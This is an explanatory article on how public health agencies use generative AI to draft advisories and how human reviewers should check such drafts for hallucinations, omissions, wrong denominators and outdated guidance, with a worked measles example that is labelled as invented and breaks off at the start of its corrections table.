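# Human review of generative AI drafts in public health work: what it should cover and where it fails

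## What do public health agencies use generative AI to write, and what does human review consist of?

Public health agencies are the national, state and local government bodies that track disease, run prevention programs and tell people how to protect themselves. Much of that work involves writing, including heat advisories, vaccination leaflets, answers to reporters and manuals for new staff. Since 2023, a growing number of agencies have drafted some of this material with generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a written request. Their policies generally require a person to check the draft before it goes out. This human review ranges from a press officer's quick read to an epidemiologist's line-by-line comparison with the evidence. Few researchers have measured how well it works inside public health agencies. Most of the measurements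 come from studies of clinicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients.

### How a language model produces a draft

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of generative AI that writes text. Its developers run an enormous body of writing through a program and adjust the program's internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, well. They then train it on sample answers and human ratings so that it follows instructions. When a press officer types a request, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats until the draft is complete.

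*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health Message Generation* reports an early, small-scale experiment. Researchers trained GPT-2, an early LLM, further on Twitter posts and had it generate tweets about folic acid. Human judges then compared these with tweets that people had written.

Prediction of this kind produces true sentences most of the time, because the training text contains many true sentences about common subjects. But no step in the process checks the finished sentence against the facts. In a notice telling residents to boil their tap water, nearly all the probability after "boil water for at least one" falls on "minute". After "for questions, call the county health department at", a telephone number is likely to come next, but the county's real number may never have appeared in the training text. Some models leave a bracketed blank there, while others produce ten digits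 in the right format. Guidance that changed after the training text was collected causes the same problem, because the model is still more likely to produce the old wording.

Many current products search the web or read an attached document before they write, which helps a lot because it gives the model correct text to work from. But the model still composes its version of the document by prediction, so it can drop an exception or attach a figure to the wrong group.

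A hallucination is content that an AI system presents as fact but that is false or has no source. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they read like the rest of the text. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Fluency is some evidence of accuracy in human writing, since people who are unsure of their subject often write about it badly, but an LLM writes fluently whether or not its content is accurate.

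### What agencies draft, and how many do it

The fullest list of uses is in *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, a 2026 guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for state, tribal, local and territorial agencies. Local health departments use generative AI to draft plain-language advisories, outreach messages in several languages and social media posts, on subjects such as heat and the respiratory virus season. Agencies that answered a 2025 CDC survey also reported using it for documents and reports, meeting summaries, computer code, and internal and external communications. CDC doesn't give the number of agencies that answered or the share reporting each use, so the survey doesn't show how common these uses are.

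JPHMP Direct's *Why and How Kansas Public Health Could Be Key* lists press releases, educational materials and training resources as examples of what generative AI can help produce. It also describes a health department that turned a short event description into a newspaper article and several social media posts. A Kansas county used ChatGPT to write procedures for tasks that its staff routinely missed, then refined the procedures before adopting them.

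The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) invited a random sample of 1,200 US local health departments to take a survey in January and February 2024, and 43% responded. According to NACCHO's *2024 Public Health Informatics Profile Highlights Need for Increased Investments* (2024), 5% of departments were using AI, most often to generate communication materials or plans. CDC cites this survey as evidence that drafting communications is the leading use. The evidence is thin, because 5% of the roughly 516 departments that responded is about 26.

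Newer surveys have found much higher use. In February 2026, the Association of Ohio Health Commissioners surveyed the state's 111 local health districts, and 54 replied. *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) reports that 83% knew of AI use in their district and 28% had a written AI policy. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because one covers the country and the other a single state, and Ohio districts already interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Still, most of the rise from 5% to 83% is probably real, because bias would have to be implausibly large to explain it.

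The Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO) surveyed state and territorial agencies for its 2025 profile and received 32 to 44 answers per question. In ASTHO's *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026), 30% reported using AI to create content and reports, 16% used it for communications campaigns and community engagement, and about a third did not use it at all. Differences of a single percentage point mean little here, because some of ASTHO's percentages do not match its own counts (16 agencies appear as 32%, and 15 agencies as 34%). The published results do not list translation, but ASTHO's *PHIG Impact Report*, a June 2026 news broadcast, mentions both translation and drafting as things agencies already do.

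Roy-Highley, Oskrochi and colleagues, in *An opportunity to seize or a threat to mitigate*, surveyed 188 UK public health specialists between December 2024 and March 2025. Only 39 answered the question about generative AI, and 54% of those used it professionally. Of the 21 users, 43% used a free personal account. In a separate group of 141 staff at the UK Health Security Agency, 42% used generative AI. The samples are small and self-selected, but the use of personal accounts matters for review because a colleague who receives a draft written that way may not know that a model produced it.

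CDC, by contrast, gave its staff an official chatbot, and describes itself as the first federal agency to provide one to every employee. According to *ChatCDC*, an entry in the AI inventory of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC began the project in October 2023 and put the chatbot into use in February 2024. It runs on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. By CDC's count, more than 10,000 staff have since held over 3 million chats with it, for writing and editing as well as coding, data analysis and summaries. *Considerations for GenAI Adoption*, a set of slides from Rogers, CDC's acting deputy chief AI officer, now lists ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini as other options.

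CDC says on its website that it sometimes uses generative AI to help create web content, social media posts, fact sheets and graphics, and that its experts always review communication materials before use. Research, data and recommendations go through a separate agency review. CDC does not specify there who counts as an expert, what the expert compares the text with, or who approves it afterwards.

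In the inventory entry, HHS answers "No" when asked whether the chatbot disseminates information to the public, but the same entry repeats CDC's statement about AI-assisted public content. The entry describes an employee reading the chatbot's output and copying it across, so both can be true if that employee counts as the publisher. In that case, the review depends heavily on how carefully the employee reads the output.

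### From request to publication

Clearance is an agency's usual chain of approvals before it publishes a text. CDC reports that local departments consistently send AI-assisted drafts through the communication and leadership review they already had. Agencies arrange this chain differently, and a very small one may have only two people in it, so the following example is generic. Suppose forecasters expect four days above 100°F and a county health director wants a press release by noon. People can intervene at seven points.

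1. Choice of sources. The press officer gathers the forecast, the state's current heat guidance and the list of cooling centers. If she picks up last year's list by mistake, the error travels all the way down the chain, because a reviewer who compares the draft with that list will find that the two agree.

2. The prompt, meaning the written request to the model. She sets the audience, length and reading level and tells the model which documents to use. Wells (2026), in *Getting Started With AI*, a guide for health department communicators, suggests asking for a source and a link for every claim and limiting the model to credible public health sources. Links speed up the checking, but someone still has to open them, since a link can be dead or lead to a page that does not support the sentence.

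3. The draft. The officer reads it against her request and can correct it, ask for another or write the thing herself. Wells also proposes having the model criticize a message as a skeptic or political opponent would. That can turn up an objection nobody had thought of, though the criticism is itself AI output and needs the same scrutiny.

4. The expert check. An environmental health specialist or epidemiologist compares each factual statement with its source: the symptoms of heat stroke, when to call 911, the opening hours. The specialist also looks for omission errors, where the draft leaves out something the reader needs. A release with no word for people who work outdoors may contain no false sentence at all, and only somebody who knows the subject is likely to notice the gap.

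5. The communications edit. An editor fixes the headline, the tone and the order, and may arrange translations. This step can put new errors in. If "call 911 if the person is confused or faints" becomes "seek help if the person feels unwell", the expert needs to see the text again. A Spanish version that a model produces after the expert check is a new text, and somebody who reads Spanish has to check it too.

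6. Sign-off. A named official approves the exact version that will go out. Some agencies add a legal reading first.

7. Correction after release. A resident rings to say that one cooling center is closed. The agency corrects its web page and social media posts and tells the newsrooms that received the release. It cannot call back the copies that people have already printed or forwarded.

Wells asks that the department's communicators and other people review all AI material before distribution, which corresponds to steps three to six. The first two steps deserve more attention than they get. Choosing the right list of cooling centers takes a few minutes at the start, but once reviewers are checking the draft against the wrong list, the mistake is very hard to see.

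### Reviewing, answering for a text, and monitoring

The specialist at step four is a reviewer, who examines all or part of the text and reports what is wrong. The named official at step six is the accountable person, who approves the text for release and answers for all of its content, including the parts that other people checked. CDC advises agencies to review every output and to have a person accountable for the final product. It also describes county human services staff who use AI to draft case documentation and remain the "author of record".

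In a small department, one person may hold both roles. It is worse when several people have read a draft but nobody has approved it because each assumed someone else had. Schott and Warner's Ohio survey suggests this might happen, since 33% of districts could not name a clear owner for decisions about AI use. But the question was about AI use in general, and those districts may well have someone who signs off on every press release.

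The heat release went through human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must check and approve each AI output before it is used. Mitchell and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any approach in which people take an active part in a system's operation, including by giving feedback or labeling data. The narrower sense suits publishing because there is a clear moment when the text becomes public.

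Some AI output reaches the public before anyone can approve it. In human-on-the-loop oversight, a person monitors the system and steps in on flagged or sampled outputs. A chatbot that answers residents at midnight can be overseen only this way, and 20% of the agencies in ASTHO's survey reported using AI for chatbots or conversational agents. *Public health communicators finding promise in AI tools* (Nicolaus, 2025) describes two such systems. Young women in Syracuse, New York, helped design a chatbot about contraception and sexual health and reviewed its responses during the design. Nurses in Johnson County, Kansas, speak with families through a handheld AI translator, which sometimes has trouble with "varicella" but can handle "chickenpox". A nurse who knows this can use the easier word or ask the parent to repeat the instruction back, but she cannot approve the translation before the parent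 hears it.

When an agency promises "human oversight" without further detail, it is easy to miss how much the review differs between kinds of text. The phrase can mean that somebody read every sentence of a press release, but for a chatbot it usually means that somebody reads some of the answers after users have received them.

### A bird flu message made in a day

Agencies use these tools mainly for speed. Olagoke, Adebayo and colleagues (2025) followed an outbreak message from prompt to audience in *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence-Generated Health Communication Material on Bird Flu Precautions*. They asked ChatGPT for a conversation of at most eight exchanges between a veterinarian and a car mechanic who keeps chickens in his backyard. The prompt required the veterinarian's answers to follow a named CDC web page and called for the Health Belief Model, which holds that people act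 when they feel at risk, expect the action to help and believe they can carry it out.

The team then checked the dialogue for length, clarity, validity and consistency with CDC's information, and made what it calls minor revisions to simplify the language and ensure accuracy. It produced pictures with the AI tool Leonardo.Ai and laid out the comic in Canva, a design program. On 14 February 2025, 100 US adults recruited online read the comic and rated it. Perceived effectiveness came to 3.83 out of 5, averaged from one question about confidence in taking precautions and one about how convincing the message was. Development, checking and the survey together took less than 24 hours.

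The speed is impressive and believable, but the small research team already had ethics approval and did not have to take the comic through an agency's clearance. An agency should read the figure as the time needed to produce a checked draft, before clearance.

The rating of 3.83 out of 5 is harder to interpret, partly because readers saw no human-made comic for comparison. The paper also expresses the rating as 77%, but this is the score divided by 5, not the share of readers whom the comic convinced. Olagoke and colleagues say their score is higher than an average of 1.68 from an earlier review, but they describe that average as the number of effectiveness measures per study. Their comparison with e-cigarette prevention messages from the US Food and Drug Administration, which scored between 3.3 and 3.8, is more relevant, although the topic and audience differ. Nearly three-quarters of the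 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the result may not hold for readers who find health information difficult.

In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, Xia, Song and Zhu (2025) directly compared human and GPT-4 messages about the HPV vaccine with a sample of 60. GPT-4's messages were more persuasive on some themes, such as side effects and stigma, while the human-written ones did better on others. Together, the two studies suggest that an LLM can draft a health message that ordinary readers find about as convincing as one written by a professional.

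Neither result measures accuracy, because readers can find a message convincing without knowing whether it is correct. The bird flu study came close to measuring accuracy when its team compared an AI draft with a CDC page and changed some of the wording. But the team didn't publish a count of the errors it found, so the changes may have corrected a dangerous instruction or only shortened a few sentences. Drafting has also become much faster, and *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, from July 2026, identifies evaluating content as the new bottleneck. A department that can produce ten versions of a heat advisory in a morning still has the same one or two specialists to read them.

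## Why should a person remain responsible for a text that AI drafted?

When drafts arrive faster than specialists can read them, the easiest response is to read less. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the reading is for. People who defend human review often conflate three claims: that a person should be responsible for the text, that a person should check it before release, and that a checked text is safe.

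Whether someone is accountable for a text, whether someone has checked it, and whether it is safe are separate questions. A county health director is accountable for a heat advisory even if she never read it, while an intern who checks every number in it may be accountable for none of them. Both can do their jobs conscientiously and the advisory can still send people to a cooling center that closed last year. Most of the arguments for human responsibility are good, but they support holding someone accountable or having someone check the text, and none of them shows that a checked text is safe.

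### Who answers when the advisory is wrong

A person should remain responsible for a text that AI drafted because the model cannot answer for its errors. If an advisory gives the owners of flooded wells a bleach dose ten times too high, a reporter will ask where the figure came from, the county board will ask who approved it, and a family that fell ill may sue. If someone asks the model why it wrote the figure, it generates a plausible explanation in the same way that it generated the figure. The agency cannot discipline the model, and no court can make it pay damages. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is mostly about people who take the blame for machines, but it still accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because nobody can hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice or the public good.

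The company that sells the model might be responsible for some failures. But it did not decide that the county needed an advisory that afternoon or choose the guidance that the press officer attached. Its engineers also work under different professional codes from health professionals, as the opinion piece *The generative illusion* (Joseph, Jose and Jose, 2025) points out.

This argument is close to decisive, but it proves less than many policies take from it. It shows that some person or body must answer for the text. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, places accountability with a natural or legal person, which could be an organization. The argument doesn't show that one official must be named, though naming one helps prevent every reader from assuming that another has approved the text. EU law has a related idea, "editorial responsibility" for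 published AI text. The argument also doesn't show that anyone has to read the draft. A director who accepted the blame for texts that nobody checked would be unwise, but still answerable for them.

Public health's ethics codes for professionals reach a similar conclusion. Discourse Labs and the National Public Health Information Coalition, an association of health communicators, have issued a working paper on the ethical use of AI. *AI helpful, but must be used cautiously* (McGill, 2025) lists the paper's five principles, which include building credibility through accuracy and "centering human judgment". Khalilah LeGrand of ASTHO, who served on the working group, told McGill that AI should not replace human expertise and that the guidelines can help clarify accountability. Cee Ann Davis, who chairs the policy committee of the American Public Health Association's ethics section, sees parallels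 with that association's Code of Ethics. She reads the code's value of professionalism and trust as calling for adequate training for anyone who uses AI in public health messages.

Applied to authorship, these principles mean that a communicator who releases an AI draft has the same duties as one who typed every word. They are voluntary, and the working paper is a first edition, so they are more a professional standard than a rule with penalties. They also mix checking with judgment. Under "centering human judgment", the checklist includes confirming that the citations are accurate, which takes more patience than judgment.

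### One mistake, many readers

A mistake in an official message can harm more people because the message reaches more people. If a clinic gives one patient the wrong bleach dose for a flooded well, one household is at risk. If a county health department publishes the same dose in an advisory, and a tenth of the 2,000 households with flooded wells follow it, 200 households are at risk. Local television may also report the wrong dose, and doctors may repeat it to patients who call.

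Few readers will check a figure from a public health agency, because checking an official source is usually a waste of time. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review, concludes that a source's authority influences both how much people trust a message and whether they verify it. So if the agency misses an error, readers will probably question it less than they would the same error in a stranger's post.

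The best argument for checking a public health text is that an error in it can reach many people. This applies equally to an advisory written by a tired epidemiologist, and agencies required clearance long before they used AI. The argument does not justify the same scrutiny for every text. A post about parking at a flu clinic is unlikely to hurt anyone, and a heat advisory held a day for another review may arrive after the worst of the heat.

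### Alarm, reassurance and trust

Some choices in a health message depend on judgment as well as facts. When a county has its first measles case in years, the agency can lead with the places where people may have caught it or with the low risk to anyone who has had the vaccine. Both statements are true, but leading with the places will probably bring more unvaccinated people forward, along with more worried parents who did not need to come. Somebody has to decide whether it is worse to miss unvaccinated people or to worry parents unnecessarily, and residents are entitled to ask why the agency chose as it did.

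*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, a 2026 article on subtle errors, lists distorted framing of risk and the omission of clinically critical subgroups separately from factual hallucinations. A draft whose numbers are all correct can still have an emphasis that the agency would not defend. If the prompt doesn't specify the emphasis, the draft gets whatever emphasis the model's training makes likely, without anyone at the agency having chosen it.

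The agency needs its own reasons for how a text balances alarm against reassurance, even if a press officer on deadline wouldn't weigh the two either and the model's version is, quite possibly, better balanced than hers. A justification that the model writes afterwards can't supply those reasons, because nobody acted on it. Even Green (2021), a critic of policies that rely on human oversight, accepts that decisions which balance conflicting goals need human discretion.

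The argument from values supports having a person answer for the message. It also supports having a person make the value judgments, mostly before the review. The researchers who made the bird flu comic told ChatGPT to follow a theory in which people act when they feel at risk. They had decided how much to worry their readers before the model wrote anything, and a reviewer who only compared the dialogue with CDC's web page would have had no reason to reconsider that decision.

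Trust also matters, because a boil-water notice protects people only if they believe it. An agency that loses trust therefore loses some of its ability to prevent illness. Glen Nowak, who teaches risk communication at the University of Georgia, told McGill that people in public health have to build trust with different groups. A parent who learns that the department invented a reference in its heat leaflet may well discount its next measles notice. This is plausible, but it would be good to measure it for AI-drafted text.

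Readers may trust a text less when they know AI drafted it. Naito cites experiments in which labeling the same content as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy, whether or not it was true. An official who stands behind the text and corrects it promptly might regain some of that trust. But advertising the review could also damage trust. If an agency promises that experts check everything and an error reveals that they only skimmed the text, the agency has to explain both the error and the inadequate review.

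### Human writers also make mistakes

These demands on AI drafts could look like a double standard, since human drafts contain errors too. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) classified such errors using corrections published by newspapers, and wrong units were common enough to have their own category. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers of literature summaries associated missing words and bad grammar with human writers. One summary, for example, referred to "inhalation of 100%" without the word "oxygen". The reviewers treated a lack of mistakes as a hint that AI had written the text.

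*Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison from a Beijing hospital. For 70 patients starting targeted drugs for rheumatic disease, it compared the consent text written by each patient's doctor with one that DeepSeek-V4-pro, a Chinese LLM, wrote from the same case data. Two physicians checked every clinical statement against the record. They found hallucinations in 27.1% of the model's texts and in none of the doctors'. Many of the hallucinations were inferences about the patient that the record did not support.

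The doctors had no clear advantage on the other two kinds of error. Omissions appeared in 20.0% of their texts and 8.6% of the model's, and inaccuracies in 7.1% and 10.0%, but with 70 pairs neither difference was statistically significant. The doctors' texts were easier to read, scoring 7.10 against the model's 7.87 on a scale from 1 to 8 where a higher score means harder text. Three rheumatologists who did not know which text was which gave the model's texts a median score of 60 and the doctors' 50. They preferred the model's texts even though they had the case data and more than a quarter of those texts contained something unsupported.

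Other recent studies also found few false statements but many omissions. *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials* reports no hallucinations in 12 composite texts from ChatGPT and DeepSeek models, but the texts averaged only 73.7% on consistency with guidelines, mostly because of omissions. Versions for readers with low health literacy scored lowest, at 69.7%, which should worry health departments because they mostly write in plain language. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports no hallucinations or distortions in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to 75 questions about research papers, but it counts 68 omissions.

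Accuracy also seems to be improving. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, 53 of 61 answers were fully accurate in 2024 and 57 in 2026. This change could be due to chance, and the other four answers in 2026 were clinically misleading. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, warns that findings from earlier models may overstate some failures of newer ones.

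That warning applies to the test closest to public health work. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 8,000 multiple-choice questions, written with the help of an LLM from UK government health guidance. GPT-4.5 answered 92.5% correctly without a web search. Five people who were not public health specialists got 88% on a sample, with a search engine and about two minutes per question. When the models had to answer in their own words, none exceeded 75%. These were early 2025 models working from memory, so the scores probably understate what a current product can do with the right document attached.

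A current model with a good source probably makes fewer errors on isolated facts than a hurried non-specialist. It is unclear whether it makes fewer than the department's own epidemiologist, because none of these studies had a model and health department staff write the same advisory. Results on consent forms and patient leaflets are a fair guide to routine educational material, but a poor guide to an outbreak notice based on guidance that changed yesterday.

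The objection seriously weakens the argument that AI drafts need checking because they are worse than human ones, but it weakens the other arguments much less. A department's best writer still has an editor, and the department still answers for what she writes. The errors that remain in good AI text can also be harder to see than a missing word. For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims about heart disease guidelines that an automated verifier had already accepted. Five were wrong, though none of the five was invented. Two gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another put a recommendation in a stronger class than the guideline did. A reviewer would need to open the guideline to notice these errors.

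The researchers estimate that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range from 0.7% to 6.7%. Many human reviewers might do no better, so it would be a mistake to dismiss automated checking. Naito is right to object that a probabilistic verifier needs verifying too, but that is a reason to test the verifier, and human reviewers need testing as well.

Naito's reply to the comparison of error rates is stronger. Where errors do serious harm, the number of bad texts matters more than the rate. A department that publishes 10 texts a month, with a serious error in one of every 20, releases one bad text every two months on average. If AI cuts the rate to one in 100 but the department publishes 60 texts a month, it releases slightly more bad texts than before. Naito has in mind places such as patent offices, which cannot control how much they receive. A health department controls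 how much it publishes, so it may decide to publish less than it could draft.

### Blame without control

Keeping a person responsible can also be unfair to that person. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in her account, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology.

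One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

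Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane, which hit the sea a little over four minutes later. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft, but news reports concentrated on the pilots.

A reviewer of AI drafts is in a better position than these operators because she can delay the text, open the source and phone a colleague, while the pilots had only minutes to act and faced contradictory alarms. Her position is closer to theirs when a manager sends her 40 posts at four in the afternoon for release at five. She did not choose the tool or the workload, but her name is on the approval. Elish thinks crumple zones form most readily just after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has investigated.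 Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses. The public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An error in an outbreak notice would usually be discovered within hours, before any inquiry.

Elish's argument is about who should answer for the text, and it doesn't imply that nobody should. The accountable person should be able to delay a release, reduce the number of drafts or stop using the tool, which in most departments means a director or head of communications. The specialist who had 90 seconds per post should answer for making an honest check in that time, while the official who set the limit should answer for any errors that such a check would miss.

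### Oversight as permission

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful tool because a person is overseeing it, and when the tool fails, blame shifts from the agency's leaders and the vendor to frontline staff.

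Much of the research behind this concerns algorithms that score people or cases, such as estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend. An official who doubts such a score can't look up the answer, because the event lies in the future, but a reviewer who doubts a bleach dose can check the state's guidance. Checking a draft should therefore work better than checking a prediction, at least for statements that have a source. The advantage is smaller for omissions, and it disappears if the reviewer has no time to check sources. Green made the same point about workload in 2025, saying that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's summary, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Studies that planted errors in AI drafts have also found that reviewers missed many of them.

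His point about permission largely applies to public health too. An agency can easily write "A person reviews everything" into a policy and end the discussion without considering whether the tool suits the task. Checking does not make a text safe. It is still worth doing because even an imperfect check removes some errors, provided that the agency does not use it as an excuse to take a larger risk.

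Green would replace this reliance on individuals with what he calls institutional oversight. The agency first has to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public then reviews that justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the tool only if it is approved. A public hearing would be excessive for software that drafts the staff newsletter, but it seems reasonable for a chatbot that answers residents' medical questions. Gathering the evidence takes much less work than a hearing. A department could plant errors in a dozen old advisories and count how many its reviewers find.

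## What must a reviewer check to establish that a draft is accurate?

A department has to decide what reviewers should do with a draft before it can count how many planted errors they find. CDC advises agencies to check AI output for accuracy, completeness and hallucinations, confirm that citations are valid, and treat generative AI as a drafting aid, "not an authority". CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health*, a guide to AI tools that search the web and write reports with citations, adds that a qualified reviewer should verify sources, facts and conclusions.

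A reviewer also needs an order to work in. She should list what the reader needs before she opens the draft. Then she splits the draft into individual claims, matches each claim to a passage in a source, tests the citations, recomputes the numbers, and checks that the guidance is current and applies locally. Finally, she compares the draft with her list to see what is missing.

### What proofreading finds

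A proofreader checks a text for language errors and internal consistency. She can catch a misspelled town, or a headline that reports 14 cases above a paragraph that reports 12. But she can't catch a wrong age for a vaccine by rereading the draft, because the correct age is in a document she hasn't opened. She will know some facts by heart, but these are often common facts that the model also gets right.

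A reviewer can spot some AI errors just by reading the draft. IBTimes UK's *Viral Canadian Politician Who Read AI Slop in Speech Apologises* describes a member of New Brunswick's legislature who read a chatbot's leftover remarks aloud, including its offer of "a more natural, flowing version" of a passage. Nobody in the chamber seemed to notice. Any proofreader would have cut that line, but a wrong figure in the same speech would have sounded normal.

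### From the draft back to the source

The reviewer lists what the draft should contain before reading it, because a smooth draft influences what seems relevant. A nurse who knows that a measles notice should mention pregnancy may not think of it after reading a well-written draft that leaves it out. For a measles notice, most of the list can come from CDC's *Measles Media Engagement Guide* (2026), written for press officers, which covers the symptoms, the groups at higher risk of complications, the signs that call for emergency care, and the advice to phone a doctor before arriving. The reviewer adds local details, such as the places where people may have caught the disease.

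Next, the reviewer splits the draft into claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. For example, a draft about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might say, "Two doses of the MMR vaccine, at 12 months and 4 years, prevent 97% of measles cases." This sentence contains one claim about the number of doses, two about ages and one about the effect. The ages are the early ends of the ranges in CDC's *Measles Vaccine Recommendations*, 12 to 15 months and 4 to 6 years. The claim about the effect is wrong, although the number is right. CDC puts two doses at 97% effective, which means a vaccinated person's risk is 97% lower than an unvaccinated person's. How many cases the vaccine prevents in a county also depends on how many people there have had it. A reviewer who judges the sentence as a whole will probably pass it, since most of it is correct.

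For each claim, the reviewer opens the source, finds the matching passage and marks it. Reading a search engine's summary does not count as opening the source. Neither does reading a passage that the model pasted into its answer, because that is also AI output. If she finds no matching passage, the claim may still be true, but the department should find a source for it or cut it. The reviewer can find hallucinations this way, as well as distortions, where the draft is close to the source but has changed "may" to "will" or widened the group that a statement covers.

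A reviewer also needs to check the draft's conclusions against its sources. A draft can correctly state that measles is spreading and that one school has low vaccination coverage, then conclude that parents should keep their children at home. If no guidance recommends that, the model has added advice without a source.

A reviewer must check that each cited work exists as described and that it supports the sentence citing it. Several fabricated citations, which refer to works that do not exist or do not exist as described, have appeared in federal health documents. To find them, the reviewer searches for each exact title and compares the authors, journal and year with the entry, which software can partly do. The reviewer then has to read enough of the work to see whether it supports the sentence. In CDC's *Clinical Questions about Measles*, one study supports the statement that vaccinated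 people who catch measles tend to have milder illness, and a different study supports the statement that they are less likely to spread it. If a draft swapped the two references, checking that both studies exist would not reveal the error.

### Numbers, dates and places

To recompute a number, a reviewer has to go back to the counts behind it. The arithmetic is usually less of a problem than the denominator, the group a percentage is taken from. For example, RT Magazine (2026), a trade publication on respiratory care, reproduced CDC's measles figures as of November 5. Of 908 children under 5 with measles, 154 (17%) had been hospitalized. A draft could easily turn this into "17% of hospitalized measles patients were under 5". The correct figure for that sentence is 27%, because 562 patients of all ages had been hospitalized. A reviewer who searched the source for "17%" would find it and might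 miss the error.

A reviewer can sometimes check one official figure against another. CDC estimates that about 90% of people without immunity who are exposed to measles become infected. If two doses of vaccine cut that risk by 97%, just under 3% of fully vaccinated people should become infected after exposure. CDC gives about 3 in 100, so the figures agree. A draft stating that 3 in 100 vaccinated people will get measles, without the words "who are exposed", would greatly overstate their risk.

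A draft can give the right count but the wrong date. CDC assigns each measles case to a year by the week in which the rash began, and its last week of 2025 ran to January 3, 2026, so a patient whose rash appeared on January 2 counts toward the 2025 total. Official counts can also differ. *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026) reports that CDC had confirmed six measles deaths for the year as of November 12, but states had reported ten. CDC and the states publish on different schedules, which may explain part of the gap. The safest fix is to include the source and date in the sentence that gives the count.

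A sentence can match an official source and still be out of date. Measles elimination means that the virus has not spread continuously within a country for 12 months or more. According to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026), the Pan American Health Organization withdrew that status from the United States on November 17, 2026, after 26 years. CDC's media guide, which dates from May, explains how a country can keep the status during an outbreak. The explanation is correct in general but no longer applies to the United States. The guide's vaccination figure for kindergarten children is also a school year old, but this matters little because coverage fell only from 92.5% to 92.4%. Case counts go out of date much faster. CDC's total rose from 3,294 in mid-September to 5,412 by November 12, so a release that still used the September number would have missed more than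 2,000 cases.

Guidance also varies by place. Babies normally get their first MMR dose at 12 months or later, but a health department can recommend an early dose at 6 to 11 months during an outbreak. *CDC Urges Extra Measles Shot for Some U.S. Travelers Amid Outbreak* reported in 2025 that only Texas and Kansas had changed their measles vaccine guidance, so a model trained on text from that time may name only those two. Even in Texas, the recommendation CDC passed on to doctors covered only the affected counties. North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS) sets its own conditions in *Measles (Rubeola) Resources for Health Care Providers*, and these include spread in the community where the infant lives.

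For travel within the United States, CDC tells doctors to follow the health department at the destination, so the same statement about babies can be right in one county but wrong in another. The reviewer has to check the date on the national guidance and then read the state's page. If the page is unclear, she should phone the state.

Only after that does the reviewer need her list, to check whether the draft includes each item. Some omissions are reasonable. For example, a social media post can link to the full list of symptoms. She should look hardest for missing exceptions, because a general instruction still reads as a complete sentence without its exception.

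### An invented measles release

The example below is invented. The county, its health officer, its cases and the state's recommendation do not exist, but the medical facts in the corrections come from current guidance. Suppose that a press officer in Alder County asks a model for a short release on November 23, 2026. Three days earlier, the state health department recommended an early MMR dose for babies aged 6 to 11 months who live in the county. The model returns this draft:

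> Measles confirmed in Alder County
>
> The Alder County Health Department has confirmed 14 measles cases since November 2. Symptoms appear 7 to 14 days after contact and include a high fever, cough, runny nose, red eyes and a rash. About 1 in 5 people who get measles end up in the hospital. Two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine are about 97% effective at preventing measles. Children should have the first dose at 12 to 15 months and the second at 4 to 6 years. Babies under 12 months are too young for the vaccine. "Please check your child's vaccination record tonight," said Dr. Helen Marsh, the county health officer. Children under 5, adults over 20 and people with weakened immune systems have a higher risk of complications and should ask their doctor how to protect themselves. If you think you have measles, call your doctor before you go in.

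The draft's spelling is correct, its sentences are consistent with each other, and its tone suits a health department. The reviewer checks the case count against the county's own records, and checks the symptoms, the 97% figure, the routine ages and the advice to call first against CDC's pages. All of these match, but the draft still has four errors.

| In the draft | What the reviewer finds | Step that finds it | Correction |
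|---|---|---|---|
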